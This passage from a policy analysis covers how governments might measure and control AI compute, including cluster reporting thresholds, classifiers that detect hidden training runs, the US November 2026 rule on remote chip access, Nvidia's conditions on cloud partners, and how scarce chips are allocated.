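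A company with 60,000 H100s would have to report its cluster if the rule meant 8-bit operations, but not if it meant 16-bit ones. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the fastest format usable for training, which favours the 8-bit reading. A company that preferred not to report would no doubt argue for the 16-bit one. Total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure, would avoid the dispute because it multiplies speed by bit length. For instance, a threshold of 1.6 billion TPP equals about 101,000 H100s at either precision.

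The two thresholds are also poorly matched, because a cluster below the capacity threshold could still train a reportable model. A cluster of 50,000 H100s, just under the lower reading of that threshold, could do so in about two months using 16-bit numbers, and even 10,000 chips could do it in about 290 days. Heim and colleagues give a more cautious figure of around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, although at 34% of the chip's rated 16-bit speed the same cluster would finish in 57 days. They acknowledge that the capacity threshold would miss some clusters capable of frontier training, but think it would still identify the most important companies.

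A single-site threshold equivalent to 51,000 H100s would have missed much of the neocloud sector. In complete servers, that many H100s can draw about 65 megawatts. CoreWeave's 43 data centres average about 20 megawatts of active power each, so the largest neocloud could hold hundreds of megawatts of AI chips and have few sites above the threshold. A threshold on a company's total holdings would cover such a company, but it would also include companies whose chips are too scattered to train one large model.

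Chips have also improved since the order. By Epoch AI's conversion, around 22,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips reach 10²⁰ operations per second at 8-bit precision. The training threshold has shrunk even more relative to the largest developers' computing capacity. OpenAI had an estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it could have devoted all of them to a single 8-bit training run at 40% utilisation, it would have passed 10²⁶ operations in about 20 hours. In practice it could not, because the chips are in different places and busy with other work. Even so, the threshold covered almost no models in 2024 and no longer distinguishes extraordinary projects from routine ones.

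### Estimating a workload from a provider's records

Heim and colleagues give two methods for estimating how much computation a customer has used. The simpler one, which they call the theoretical budget, uses only billing data. The provider multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the time the customer had them and an assumed utilisation rate.

A customer that rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days could perform at most 5 × 10²⁵ operations at full 8-bit speed, so the provider can rule out a run of 10²⁶ on that cluster from the bill alone. It cannot rule out a run above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. At 40% of the 16-bit speed, the total would be almost exactly 10²⁵, and whether the customer exceeded the threshold would depend on details that are not in the bill. The method therefore works well for clearing most customers but poorly for judging those close to a threshold.

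For those, the provider can use an empirical budget based on measurements. Chips have counters that record how many instructions they execute. The provider may also be able to measure how fast data moves in and out of a chip's memory, how much traffic passes between machines and how much power each machine draws. Power is the crudest of these measures because it does not rise in proportion to the work done, though a provider could calibrate it for a particular chip. Even a perfect count gives only an upper limit for any one model, since a customer may have used some of the operations for failed experiments or something else.

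How much a provider can measure depends on the type of rental. A provider that manages the machines through its own software can usually read their counters. In a "bare metal" rental, the customer runs all the software on the machine, so the provider may be able to measure only power use and network traffic, because it still controls the power supply and the network.

The type of workload a customer runs is harder to establish than the amount of computing power it uses. Heim and colleagues would first exclude small workloads, which removes nearly all customers. They expected a frontier training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, with regular patterns of traffic between machines and little traffic to the internet. In interviews with six providers between October 2023 and February 2024, they learned that providers often already collect such data to improve their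 services.

Under the proposed classification procedure, a provider would first make a list, possibly short, of the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model. It would run known workloads on each one, record their characteristics and use the results to set thresholds or train a classifier. Customers renting such a configuration would declare what they meant to do with it. The provider would compare the declaration with the classifier's result and question the customer if the two disagreed or the classifier was uncertain. The declaration is useful because the regulator could penalise a false one even where the classifier's result alone would prove little.

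When Heim and colleagues wrote, the best evidence for such classifiers came from academic computing centres. Classifiers had distinguished AI workloads of ten model types with 95% accuracy, using records of more than 3,000 jobs from a cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Heim and colleagues did not rely heavily on this result because the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on only a few hardware set-ups, and nobody had tried to hide anything. An error rate of 5% could also be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to the government.

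### Later tests of classification

Two tests in 2026 examined whether model training can be hidden. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier to decide whether a chip was training a model or doing something else. It used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. None of these exposes the customer's code or data. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU, from laptop chips to the B200.

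The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It found 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work. Undeclared training runs are presumably rare, however, so many of a provider's flags would be false. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are undeclared training. The classifier would probably catch all ten, but it would also flag about 30 legitimate jobs, so about three in four flags would be false. The provider can set the classifier to flag fewer jobs, but it will then miss more training runs. A flag is a reason to question the customer, but it would be weak grounds for cutting off the customer's access.

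Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds trying to defeat their own classifier, using 20 families of disguise. To simulate an opponent using a new kind of disguise, they tested each family on a classifier that had not been trained on it. Average accuracy was 92%, or 95% excluding disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier, but it was below 90% for five families and fell to 43% for the hardest. Accuracy also depended on the hardware. A classifier trained on one data-centre chip usually did well on another, but one trained on consumer chips often did worse than chance on data-centre chips.

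The readings come from software, so whoever controls it could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer cannot tamper with the provider's system, which is reasonable for managed machines but may not hold for bare metal. It does not hold for a developer that owns its cluster, which could invent readings or replay old ones. One remedy is to build the meter into the chip, which gives a regulator better reason to believe that a report came from the hardware it describes. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes such meters, which track clock cycles or other signs of activity.

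Another remedy is to measure from outside the machine. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on AI models that were not in its training data. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, testing each against a classifier trained on the other three. The classifier detected at least 99% of the training runs for three of the disguises. For the fourth it detected between 48% and 88%, which an additional rule raised to at least 98%.

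The disguises also slowed the training by between 28% and 69%. If similar slowdowns occurred on a large cluster, the 290-day run on 10,000 H100s would take between 13 months and more than two and a half years. This supports Heim and colleagues' argument, made without measurements, that evasion would use up a lot of a developer's computing power. The slowdown would not deter a developer with spare chips and no deadline.

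None of these results shows that the methods work at the scale the rules cover. Gargiulo and Kulp measured one chip, running models of up to 21 billion parameters, and Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips together. A frontier run uses tens of thousands. Scale might make detection easier, because so many chips working in step produce network traffic that is hard to hide, and Rahman and Tajdari detected nearly all of their runs on several chips. But an outside probe needs physical access to the machines and probably a continuous presence on site, which is more like an arms control inspection than a review of cloud billing records. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a follow-up on the same type of chip, addresses how to check a declaration, which is the task a regulator would face.

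*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference, which the classifiers try to distinguish, may not stay separate enough to regulate differently, because models gain ability from extra computation while they answer and from more powerful adaptation after the main training. The 2024 proposal defined training broadly enough to include refinement by reinforcement learning, in which a model typically produces a great many answers, which is inference, and then learns from them. A classifier that counted only the learning could put the run well below a threshold that the whole process had passed.

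### Peak speed, resale and divided work

A capacity report in peak operations per second does not measure use. Two providers with 50,000 H100s each would file identical reports, even if one ran its chips day and night and the other was still waiting for a power connection. Peak capacity is useful for identifying who could train a dangerous model, because idle chips can be put to work. But regulators need usage data to decide whether a country has too little computing power, or whether large customers are crowding out small ones. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers supply anonymous totals of actual usage for purposes like these. Hours rented, by type of chip, would be a simple start, although customers who reserve capacity may pay for hours they do not use.

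Resale can make the total too high. Suppose a neocloud owns 50,000 chips and leases 20,000 of them to Microsoft, which rents them to a developer. If all three companies report the capacity available to them, the government will count 90,000 chips. The order allowed this problem because it covered anyone who might "acquire, develop, or possess" a cluster, without saying whether leasing one counts as acquiring it. A better rule would require the company that operates the machines to report them once, with their location, and require everyone who leases or resells them to name the operator. Regulators could then also trace a chip to the customer using it, which matters more for enforcement than an accurate national total.

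Dividing a workload among providers creates the opposite error. A customer that rents 10,000 H100s from each of ten providers for 29 days can perform 10²⁵ operations with each and 10²⁶ altogether. Each provider would accurately report that its customer stayed far below the American threshold. The customer does not have to use the clusters at the same time, because it can train a model partly on one and then move it to the next.

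Heim and colleagues have two replies to the objection that a developer could stay below the reporting threshold by splitting its training among providers. First, providers should record the speed of the cluster as well as the total computation used, because a customer with enough chips to cross the threshold in a few months is worth noticing even if it leaves after one month. Second, a well-placed threshold would make splitting laborious. A new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much computation as the last, so if the threshold is slightly above the computation used for existing models, a developer would need roughly ten providers to hide the next one. Few companies can supply clusters of that size, and the developer would have to deal with most of them without attracting attention.

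The second reply was stronger in early 2024 than it is now. It depends on the threshold staying near the frontier and on few providers having large clusters, but the growth of neoclouds has increased the number of such providers. Leading developers also normally divide their work among several companies because no single one has enough chips, so a regulator that relied on each provider's separate report would undercount the computing power used by law-abiding customers too.

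When a customer splits its training across several providers, someone has to add up the computing power it uses at each. Providers could exchange information about customers, but because they are competitors, this might break antitrust law. It seems simpler for each provider to report large customers to the regulator, at a threshold well below the one that applies to the developer, and for the regulator to calculate the total. The regulator would need a reliable way of knowing that ten accounts belong to one company. It would also need sound classification, as Rahman and Tajdari point out, because training that a customer passes off as something else at each provider would be left out of the total.

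### Who may see the reports

BIS called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. On paper, the Defense Production Act gives strong protection by prohibiting the government from disclosing what companies submit, unless the President determines that keeping it secret would be contrary to the national defence.

Information about customers and timing needs more protection than total capacity, because it contains most of the commercial secrets. Companies publish their total capacity when it suits them, as CoreWeave does for investors and OpenAI has done in gigawatts. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts is also hard to conceal. But a rival who sees a report that a particular developer will take over 60,000 chips in September knows when to expect that developer's next model. A chip supplier could also learn from it how badly the provider needs the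 next delivery. The 2024 proposal asked for this sort of forward-looking notice.

Reporting everything to one office would create a security risk. The office would hold the locations of the country's largest clusters, the names of the models trained on them and a description of how each company guards its weights. A foreign intelligence service that breached it would not have to gather this information from each company separately. Leaving the detailed records with the providers, as Heim and colleagues propose, would reduce the risk, but a regulator who sees only general figures will find it harder to suspect a violation.

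The public could still receive totals. Under another section of the Defense Production Act, American arms exporters report their "offsets", the side benefits they promise to foreign buyers. BIS publishes combined figures and does not disclose an individual firm's data without the firm's permission, according to its *Reporting for Calendar Year 2025 on Offsets Agreements* (2026). This would work less well for AI clusters if only a handful of companies reported. If three companies reported, for example, each could subtract its own figure from the total and make a fair guess at the other two. BIS would then have to publish broad ranges or lower the reporting threshold to include more companies.

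### Estimating capacity from outside

Without a reporting duty, governments and the public depend on estimates from researchers such as Epoch AI. Its 2026 estimates draw on what chip vendors and their customers disclose about sales, spending and electrical power. They are good enough to support broad conclusions, such as that five companies own most of the world's AI compute, because an error of several percentage points would hardly change the policy argument.

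Estimates for a single company depend more on assumptions. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's rule of thumb for a data centre's power draw would give only about 1.36 million chips if all of them were H100s. The first figure is more than a quarter higher because of what it assumes about newer, more efficient chips. A regulator with an inventory of the company's chips would not need those assumptions.

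Sales figures also do not show where chips are after the first delivery. The chips might be in a warehouse, in transit or in a country where the vendor did not expect them. Knowing who owns the chips is not enough to identify who is renting them, and estimates based on sales cannot show that a particular customer trained a particular model. These estimates are weakest for companies that disclose nothing, including any that are trying to hide.

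Outside estimates would still be useful if reporting became compulsory, because they do not depend on companies reporting honestly. Heim and colleagues support a registry in which companies would have to report each sale or transfer of advanced chips. If the registry showed that a provider had received 80,000 chips and the provider declared 50,000, an inspector would know to ask about the other 30,000.

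## Checking customers and licensing remote access

A government learns from a capacity report that a cluster exists and who operates it, but it needs a separate rule to control who may rent the cluster. The United States had no general rule of this kind for chips abroad until November 2026. Its export controls covered the sale and shipment of advanced chips, so a Chinese company that could not legally buy an H100 could rent one, or ten thousand, in Malaysia.

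### How renting escaped the export controls

The US Export Administration Regulations apply to movements of goods, software and technology. A company may need a licence to send a chip out of the United States, send it from one foreign country to another (a "reexport"), or change its use or user within a foreign country (an "in-country transfer"). BIS has used these rules since October 2022 to keep the best AI chips from buyers in China. However, someone who rents a chip over a network receives only the results of its calculations.

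In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces the gap to January 2009, when BIS advised that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the regulations. BIS repeated the advice in 2014. Neither opinion had much to do with AI, but both still applied when Chinese developers began looking for chips abroad.

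Noah Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes several of the resulting deals. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, through a data centre in Indonesia. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. All this was legal, and Chinese companies could also rent chips inside the United States, though Tan thinks they mostly preferred other countries, where American agencies have less power to collect intelligence.

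BIS could have used the licences it issued for chip exports to set conditions on remote access. Tan suggests that it chose not to because it did not yet consider such access an imminent threat.

### Four earlier remedies

Egan and Heim proposed a "know your customer" (KYC) scheme in October 2023, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Cloud companies would verify the identity of customers whose use of computing power passed a threshold, keep records on them and report high-risk customers to the government. The threshold would rise as the most advanced AI models used more computing power, so ordinary customers would not notice the scheme. They also wanted the government to persuade other countries to join and to hire enough experts to run the scheme.

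In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made US cloud companies collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, verify the customer's identity and find out who ultimately owned it. The rule had no minimum size and covered even free trials. It was aimed mainly at hackers who rent American servers under false names, a problem that an executive order of January 2021 had told the department to address. It would also have required the reports on foreign customers' large training runs that Executive Order 14110 called for. The rule would have bound only American providers and, through them, their foreign resellers, so a Malaysian company that bought its own chips would not have had to check its customers.

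The department does not appear to have issued a final version. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the training reports, but left the 2021 order on identity checks in place, so the department could still finalize the identity-check rules.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025, addressed the problem by sorting countries into three tiers that determined how many chips they could import. Close allies could import freely, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes could import almost nothing. Each country in the middle tier received a quota of 790 million TPP, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, and could double it through an agreement with Washington. A quota limits how many chips a foreign company could rent in Indonesia, for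 example, but it does not prevent a Chinese company from renting all of them. The rule also introduced a control on the weights of certain advanced models and gave US cloud providers guidance on recognising suspicious cases.

BIS announced in May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, that it would not enforce the rule. BIS never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinds it.

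The proposed Remote Access Security Act would count remote access to a controlled chip as an export, so BIS could require licences for cloud services wherever the chips were, including in the United States. BIS could also impose civil and criminal penalties on providers that broke the rules, but the Act would not oblige it to use any of these powers. The House of Representatives passed a first version in 2024 as part of a larger package, which stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised version in January 2026, but it does not appear to have become law. BIS based its November rule on an existing statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

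### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an "interim final rule", which binds companies while BIS takes comments, here until 19 January 2027. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) notes that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

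Following Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, BIS writes "Super Intelligence" (SI) wherever earlier rules had "artificial intelligence". An "advanced SI semiconductor" is therefore an AI chip of the kind already subject to export controls, and the term does not indicate how capable a model is.

The main provision requires a company to get a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre in any foreign country that provides significant computing power to certain customers. BIS will review applications case by case and has announced no presumption of refusal.

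The rule covers customers headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the list of countries under US arms embargoes, which includes China (with Hong Kong), Russia and Iran. It also covers any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, so it applies to a Singapore subsidiary of a Hangzhou company but not to the Shanghai office of an American company. Operators and exporters must investigate direct and indirect ownership, which is most of the work in a KYC check.

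According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, "significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the ratings of all the chips involved. It is less clear whether operators should calculate this sum for each customer or for all customers together. BIS's introduction refers to access for "an entity", which suggests a separate count for each customer, but Morrison Foerster refers to access for "companies", which suggests a single total. A cautious operator would use a single total for all its affected customers.

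An operator cannot avoid the threshold by serving a customer from several buildings, because the sum includes "linked data centres". These are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Many cloud companies run their sites roughly this way to cope with failures and peaks in demand. Morrison Foerster suggests that these companies consider putting customers from the listed countries on separate systems.

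Liability depends on "knowledge" at the time of the transaction, which in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS can infer this awareness when a company deliberately avoids finding out. The test protects a seller whose customer lied convincingly, but it is much less likely to protect one who never asked.

A data centre's owner or operator also needs a licence if chips imported for a local bank are later rented to a Chinese developer above the threshold, even if somebody else imported them. BIS can require this because the regulations already define a change of end use within a country as a transfer. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the requirement, since BIS has ruled out the usual exemption for products with a small share of American content.

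BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show each user, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. The exemption will matter greatly to ByteDance and Alibaba, whose main businesses depend on such systems. Operators will also find it the hardest part of the rule to check. Developers train recommender systems on the same chips as language models, and the classifiers that Rahman, Tajdari and others have tested were built to separate training from other work, so they would probably label both as training. An operator would have to rely on the customer's declaration, backed by a contract, or inspect the customer's code.

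Data centres that were already serving affected customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. Applying by then is not enough, so the operator bears the risk that BIS is slow. An operator that misses the deadline "may face future export restrictions". These look milder than a fine but could be serious, because a cloud company that cannot buy the next generation of chips will soon have little to rent out.

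A separate provision now requires a licence for advanced chips going to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), whoever the final customer is. Chips for companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt as long as the exporter reports on them, which Stan says it must do monthly. The exemption does not extend to the remote-access provision, so an American hyperscaler in Singapore can receive its chips without a licence but still needs one to put them in a data centre that serves a Chinese developer above the threshold.

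The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. The department has said it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and that it may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

### The threshold in chips

The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so at least 758 are needed to exceed the threshold. That many chips would fill 95 eight-chip servers, which together draw about one megawatt.

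Newer chips reach the line much sooner. Nvidia's GB200 systems come as racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs, which the company rates at 360,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, not counting the shortcut that skips zeros. That works out at 5,000 trillion per GPU and a TPP of 40,000. Exactly 300 GPUs therefore make 12 million, and one more exceeds it. Four full racks hold 288 and remain below. (Nvidia also uses the name GB200 for a module with two of these GPUs, so the same limit is 150 modules.)

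BIS has set this threshold far below the others that US rules have used.

| Rule | What the limit applied to | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule | Remote access for affected customers | 12 million | about 760 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, low-volume exception | One recipient's chips in a year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, quota | One middle-tier country | 790 million | about 50,000 |
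| Executive Order 14110 | One cluster | 800 million or 1.6 billion, depending on precision | about 51,000 or 101,000 |

A Chinese company can now rent less than half the computing power that a company elsewhere could import each year under the low-volume exception. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes the exception as covering amounts of computing power that posed no significant risk to national security. BIS meant it for buyers outside the embargoed countries, so the two limits need not match.

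A cluster at the limit is too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. At 40% of its 16-bit peak, it would need almost 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. There are still reasons to set the limit this low. BIS wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, and running one takes far fewer chips. A low limit also makes it harder to avoid licensing by splitting up a large job. A developer wanting the equivalent of 51,000 H100s without a licence would have to find nearly 70 unconnected data centres.

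However, TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't account for how long a customer rents the chips. A customer that rents 5,000 H100s for a week needs a licence, but one that rents 700 for two years does not, even though it performs about 15 times as much computation. If the concern is training, adding a limit on total operations would address it better.

### An operator in Johor

A hypothetical cloud company headquartered in Kuala Lumpur shows how the provisions interact. It owns 4,000 H100s in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and another 1,000 near Kuala Lumpur.

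One customer is an AI developer whose parent is headquartered in Hangzhou. The developer signed its contract through a Singapore subsidiary and rents 600 chips in Johor. The parent's location brings the developer within the rule, but 600 chips total only 9.5 million TPP, so the operator needs no licence.

In December the developer asks for 250 more chips at the other site. If the operator runs the two sites separately, each stays under the threshold. If it runs them as a single system, moving jobs and copying data between them, the total is 13.5 million TPP and it needs a licence before it hands over the new chips, though it could offer 157 of them without a licence.

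A reseller in Singapore rents another 500 chips and does not disclose its customers. The rule covers indirect access, so if the reseller gives a company in Shenzhen access to 200 of them, the operator may have to add those to the developer's 600. The total would then be 12.7 million TPP, which is over the limit if BIS counts all affected customers together. The operator's best protection is a contract that requires the reseller to name its large customers and their parent companies.

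The operator also serves a Chinese online retailer that uses 1,200 chips to recommend products. The chips total 19 million TPP but fall under the exception. If the retailer then starts training a chatbot on them, the operator needs a licence, but it may not know this because the chips stay in place and the bill doesn't change. If the retailer had already been training its chatbot before 19 November, the operator would have until 17 February to obtain the licence or end that part of the service.

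Finally, the operator wants to buy four GB200 racks to serve Malaysian banks. It does not plan to serve Chinese customers with them, and the racks total less than 12 million TPP. The seller still needs a licence to ship them because Malaysia is one of the five countries and the operator is not American. A US company could receive identical racks at a neighbouring site with only a report.

Some tenants are barred regardless of size. On 24 November, BIS put the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed International and six related companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, over the suspected diversion of AI chips. Malaysia's investment authority then set out to advise every data centre in the country not to host, lease space to or serve the seven. They include Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary that reportedly ran Nvidia chips in a Johor data centre for Alibaba (Tan Ai Leng, 2026, *Malaysia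 to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*).

### Conditions that sellers have added

The operator in Johor may find its suppliers stricter than BIS. Nvidia had begun to limit its customers' Chinese business before the rule appeared. The Financial Times reported early in November that Nvidia was telling data-centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*).

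Nvidia's limit is a share of a provider's chips, which is an odd measure of risk. The operator in Johor, with 5,000 chips, could rent nearly 2,500 to Chinese developers and meet Nvidia's condition, but it would need a licence from BIS to rent them more than 757. A provider that rented all of its 500 chips to one Chinese company would break Nvidia's condition but comply with the BIS rule. Nvidia's limit perhaps works better as a test of whether a neocloud is a real business or a front for one foreign customer.

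After the rule took effect, some resellers of Nvidia's chips went much further. CNBC reported on 26 November, citing two people familiar with the matter, that sellers had told neoclouds they would supply no GPUs if any of the capacity would go to Chinese companies. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) adds that thousands of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, many originally meant for data centres with Chinese customers, have come up for sale since the rule began, and that their rental prices have slipped.

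The sellers' caution makes commercial sense. A distributor earns the same on a chip whether a bank or a Chinese developer ends up using it, but it risks being blacklisted only in the second case. It also has no practical way to keep checking a neocloud's customers for years after delivery, and a flat refusal avoids the need to. As a result, a Chinese company may be unable to rent even the 757 chips that BIS permits, or chips for the recommender systems that BIS deliberately exempted. An operator can apply to BIS for a licence but has nowhere to appeal a distributor's refusal.

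Nvidia has since asked its customers for more information, and neoclouds must list their own customers before it allocates chips. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, on 30 November it also began requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which had been optional. The software collects data on the chips' condition and inventory and combines them with communication delays to estimate where the machines are. It already covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

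A machine's response time can reveal its location because signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a machine answers a server in Singapore within five milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the machine is within 500 kilometres. It could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, which is over 2,500 kilometres from Singapore. A slow answer is much weaker evidence of location, since congestion or a deliberate pause can delay a reply. An owner could also have a different machine answer, so the method depends on the chip having a hard-to-copy way to prove its identity.

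Location tracking addresses chip smuggling but not remote rental. A company in Hangzhou can use a chip in Johor over the internet while the chip stays at the location listed in its export papers. To detect this, Nvidia would need to know who the customer is.

### Whether the controls are worth their cost

The security argument for the rule is mainly about consistency. If the United States won't sell a Chinese company a chip because of what the company could do with it, letting the company use the same chip over a network defeats the purpose. A company can train a model about as well on remote chips as on its own, although weapons that must work without a connection still need their own chips. Proponents also think the rule would benefit American developers commercially and give Washington more leverage in negotiations over chip sales.

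US policy is less consistent than this argument assumes. In January 2026, BIS moved direct sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review, on certain conditions. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the change covered only chips with a TPP below 21,000, so it excluded Blackwell. Since the new remote-access rule provides for case-by-case review of access to any advanced chip, a Chinese company could have a better chance of renting Blackwell chips than of buying them. How BIS handles the first applications will show whether it intends this result.

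At 40% of their 16-bit peak, INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips could train a model past the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in seven or eight weeks, though that model would be well behind the best of 2026. Tencent's 15,000 chips could do the same in a little over a week. Noah Tan reports the view that INF Tech's chips are enough to adapt frontier models but orders of magnitude too few to train new ones, which seems too relaxed given how soon they could pass the EU threshold.

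However, a provider can end remote access, an advantage over sales that Egan and Heim recognised in 2023. A smuggled chip cannot be recovered. While Chinese developers rented from companies that depend on American technology, Washington could threaten to cut them off in a crisis, though Tan argues that it can use this leverage only once. US surveillance law also reaches customers of American clouds, but outsiders cannot judge how valuable the intelligence was. If the rule drives these customers to smugglers or Chinese chipmakers, the United States will know less about what they are doing and have less power over it.

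The rule's effect depends heavily on whether BIS can enforce it. Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that BIS is already stretched by its controls on hardware. BIS must now also judge licence applications from data centres around the world and detect data centres that never applied. Malaysia alone has approved 117 data centres, 55 of which are operating. The customers the rule most concerns are also the best able to evade it. They can set up shell companies whose owners are hard to trace, hide their internet addresses and rent 700 chips from each of ten operators. Under the rule, no single body is responsible for adding up a customer's rentals across unconnected companies.

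Corporate identities can be confusing even on the blacklist. BIS listed three companies under Malaysia in November. The Malaysian trade ministry replied that one of them, Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary PT Megaspeed International, was neither a Malaysian company nor a tenant of any data centre in Malaysia.

For now, the rule is having an effect without much enforcement. Distributors have refused sales, owners have put chips up for resale and the Malaysian government has sent out warnings, all before BIS could have inspected anything. The companies fear losing access to American chips more than they fear an audit. That fear works well on established businesses that depend on continued supply, but it does little to deter a front company that needs one delivery and then expects to disappear. The controls may well end most open renting by large Chinese firms without stopping deliberate evaders.

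Lawyers also dispute what the rule implies about the legal status of earlier deployments. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's statements on this as "significant but contestable". BIS presents the new control as an extension of existing ones and notes that companies already needed a licence to export advanced chips "for" entities with Chinese headquarters. Read broadly, that requirement could cover chips that a neocloud in Johor bought to serve a single Chinese tenant. The neocloud would answer that it had relied on BIS's advice, given since 2009, that cloud computing was outside the regulations. An operator that applies for a licence by February must describe its existing service to the agency that might consider it a violation, so some operators may prefer to drop the customer quietly. An explicit amnesty for past services disclosed in time would have given BIS a better picture of the market.

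Most of the lost business is outside the United States. Chinese customers had reserved much of the capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years, and operators had borrowed and built because of these contracts. Mustaffa (2026), in *Sudden chill amid a boom*, quotes a property consultant in Johor who expects projects that depend on Chinese customers to struggle for funding, though he says that investors have become more selective rather than left. A former manager of a Malaysian project thought that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in the region might never materialise. He spoke anonymously, a few days after the rule took effect, so the figure is a guess. Data centres that mostly serve social media and online shopping should suffer less, provided that their suppliers honour the exception.

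China has threatened countermeasures and has carried out such threats before. When the United States extended its export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which American arms manufacturers need for magnets. The restrictions lasted until the two governments agreed to a one-year truce.

The rule also appears to leave Chinese companies free to rent chips in American data centres. When Nvidia sells a chip to a cloud company in Virginia, there is no export for BIS to license, and a Chinese developer could still rent the chip. Tan warned in May that controls on foreign data centres alone would encourage Chinese companies to consider American ones. Chinese companies would be easier to monitor there, and the rent would go to American companies, which may be why officials in Washington have not hurried to stop the practice.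 BIS would probably need the Remote Access Security Act to require a licence for these rentals.

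## Deciding who is served first when chips are scarce

Most customers need no licence to rent AI chips, but they still compete for them, and companies decide almost entirely among themselves who is served first. A government can move some customers ahead of others by ordering suppliers to serve defence customers first, requiring chip sellers to offer their goods to domestic buyers before foreign ones, or reserving capacity for researchers and small firms.

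### Allocation without public rules

Cloud providers allocate scarce chips partly by price. The rate for a one-year H100 rental rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited in *硅谷AI现状* (2026), an account of the contest for compute by the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Providers also choose customers by how much they can commit to. QbitAI reports that some cloud companies now ask for multi-year contracts, prepayments of up to 30% and even a third-party payment guarantee from startups that used to pay by the hour. *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era* (Stevens, 2026) includes a similar account of multi-year commitments from Archera, which sells insurance for them and so has an interest in describing them as unavoidable.

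Customers who cannot commit to long contracts also pay more. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that data-centre companies earn about $40 million per megawatt a year from contracts of three to six months, and between $9.7 million and $18.7 million from five-year contracts. The contracts cover different chips and services, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that short-term customers pay two to four times as much for similar capacity.

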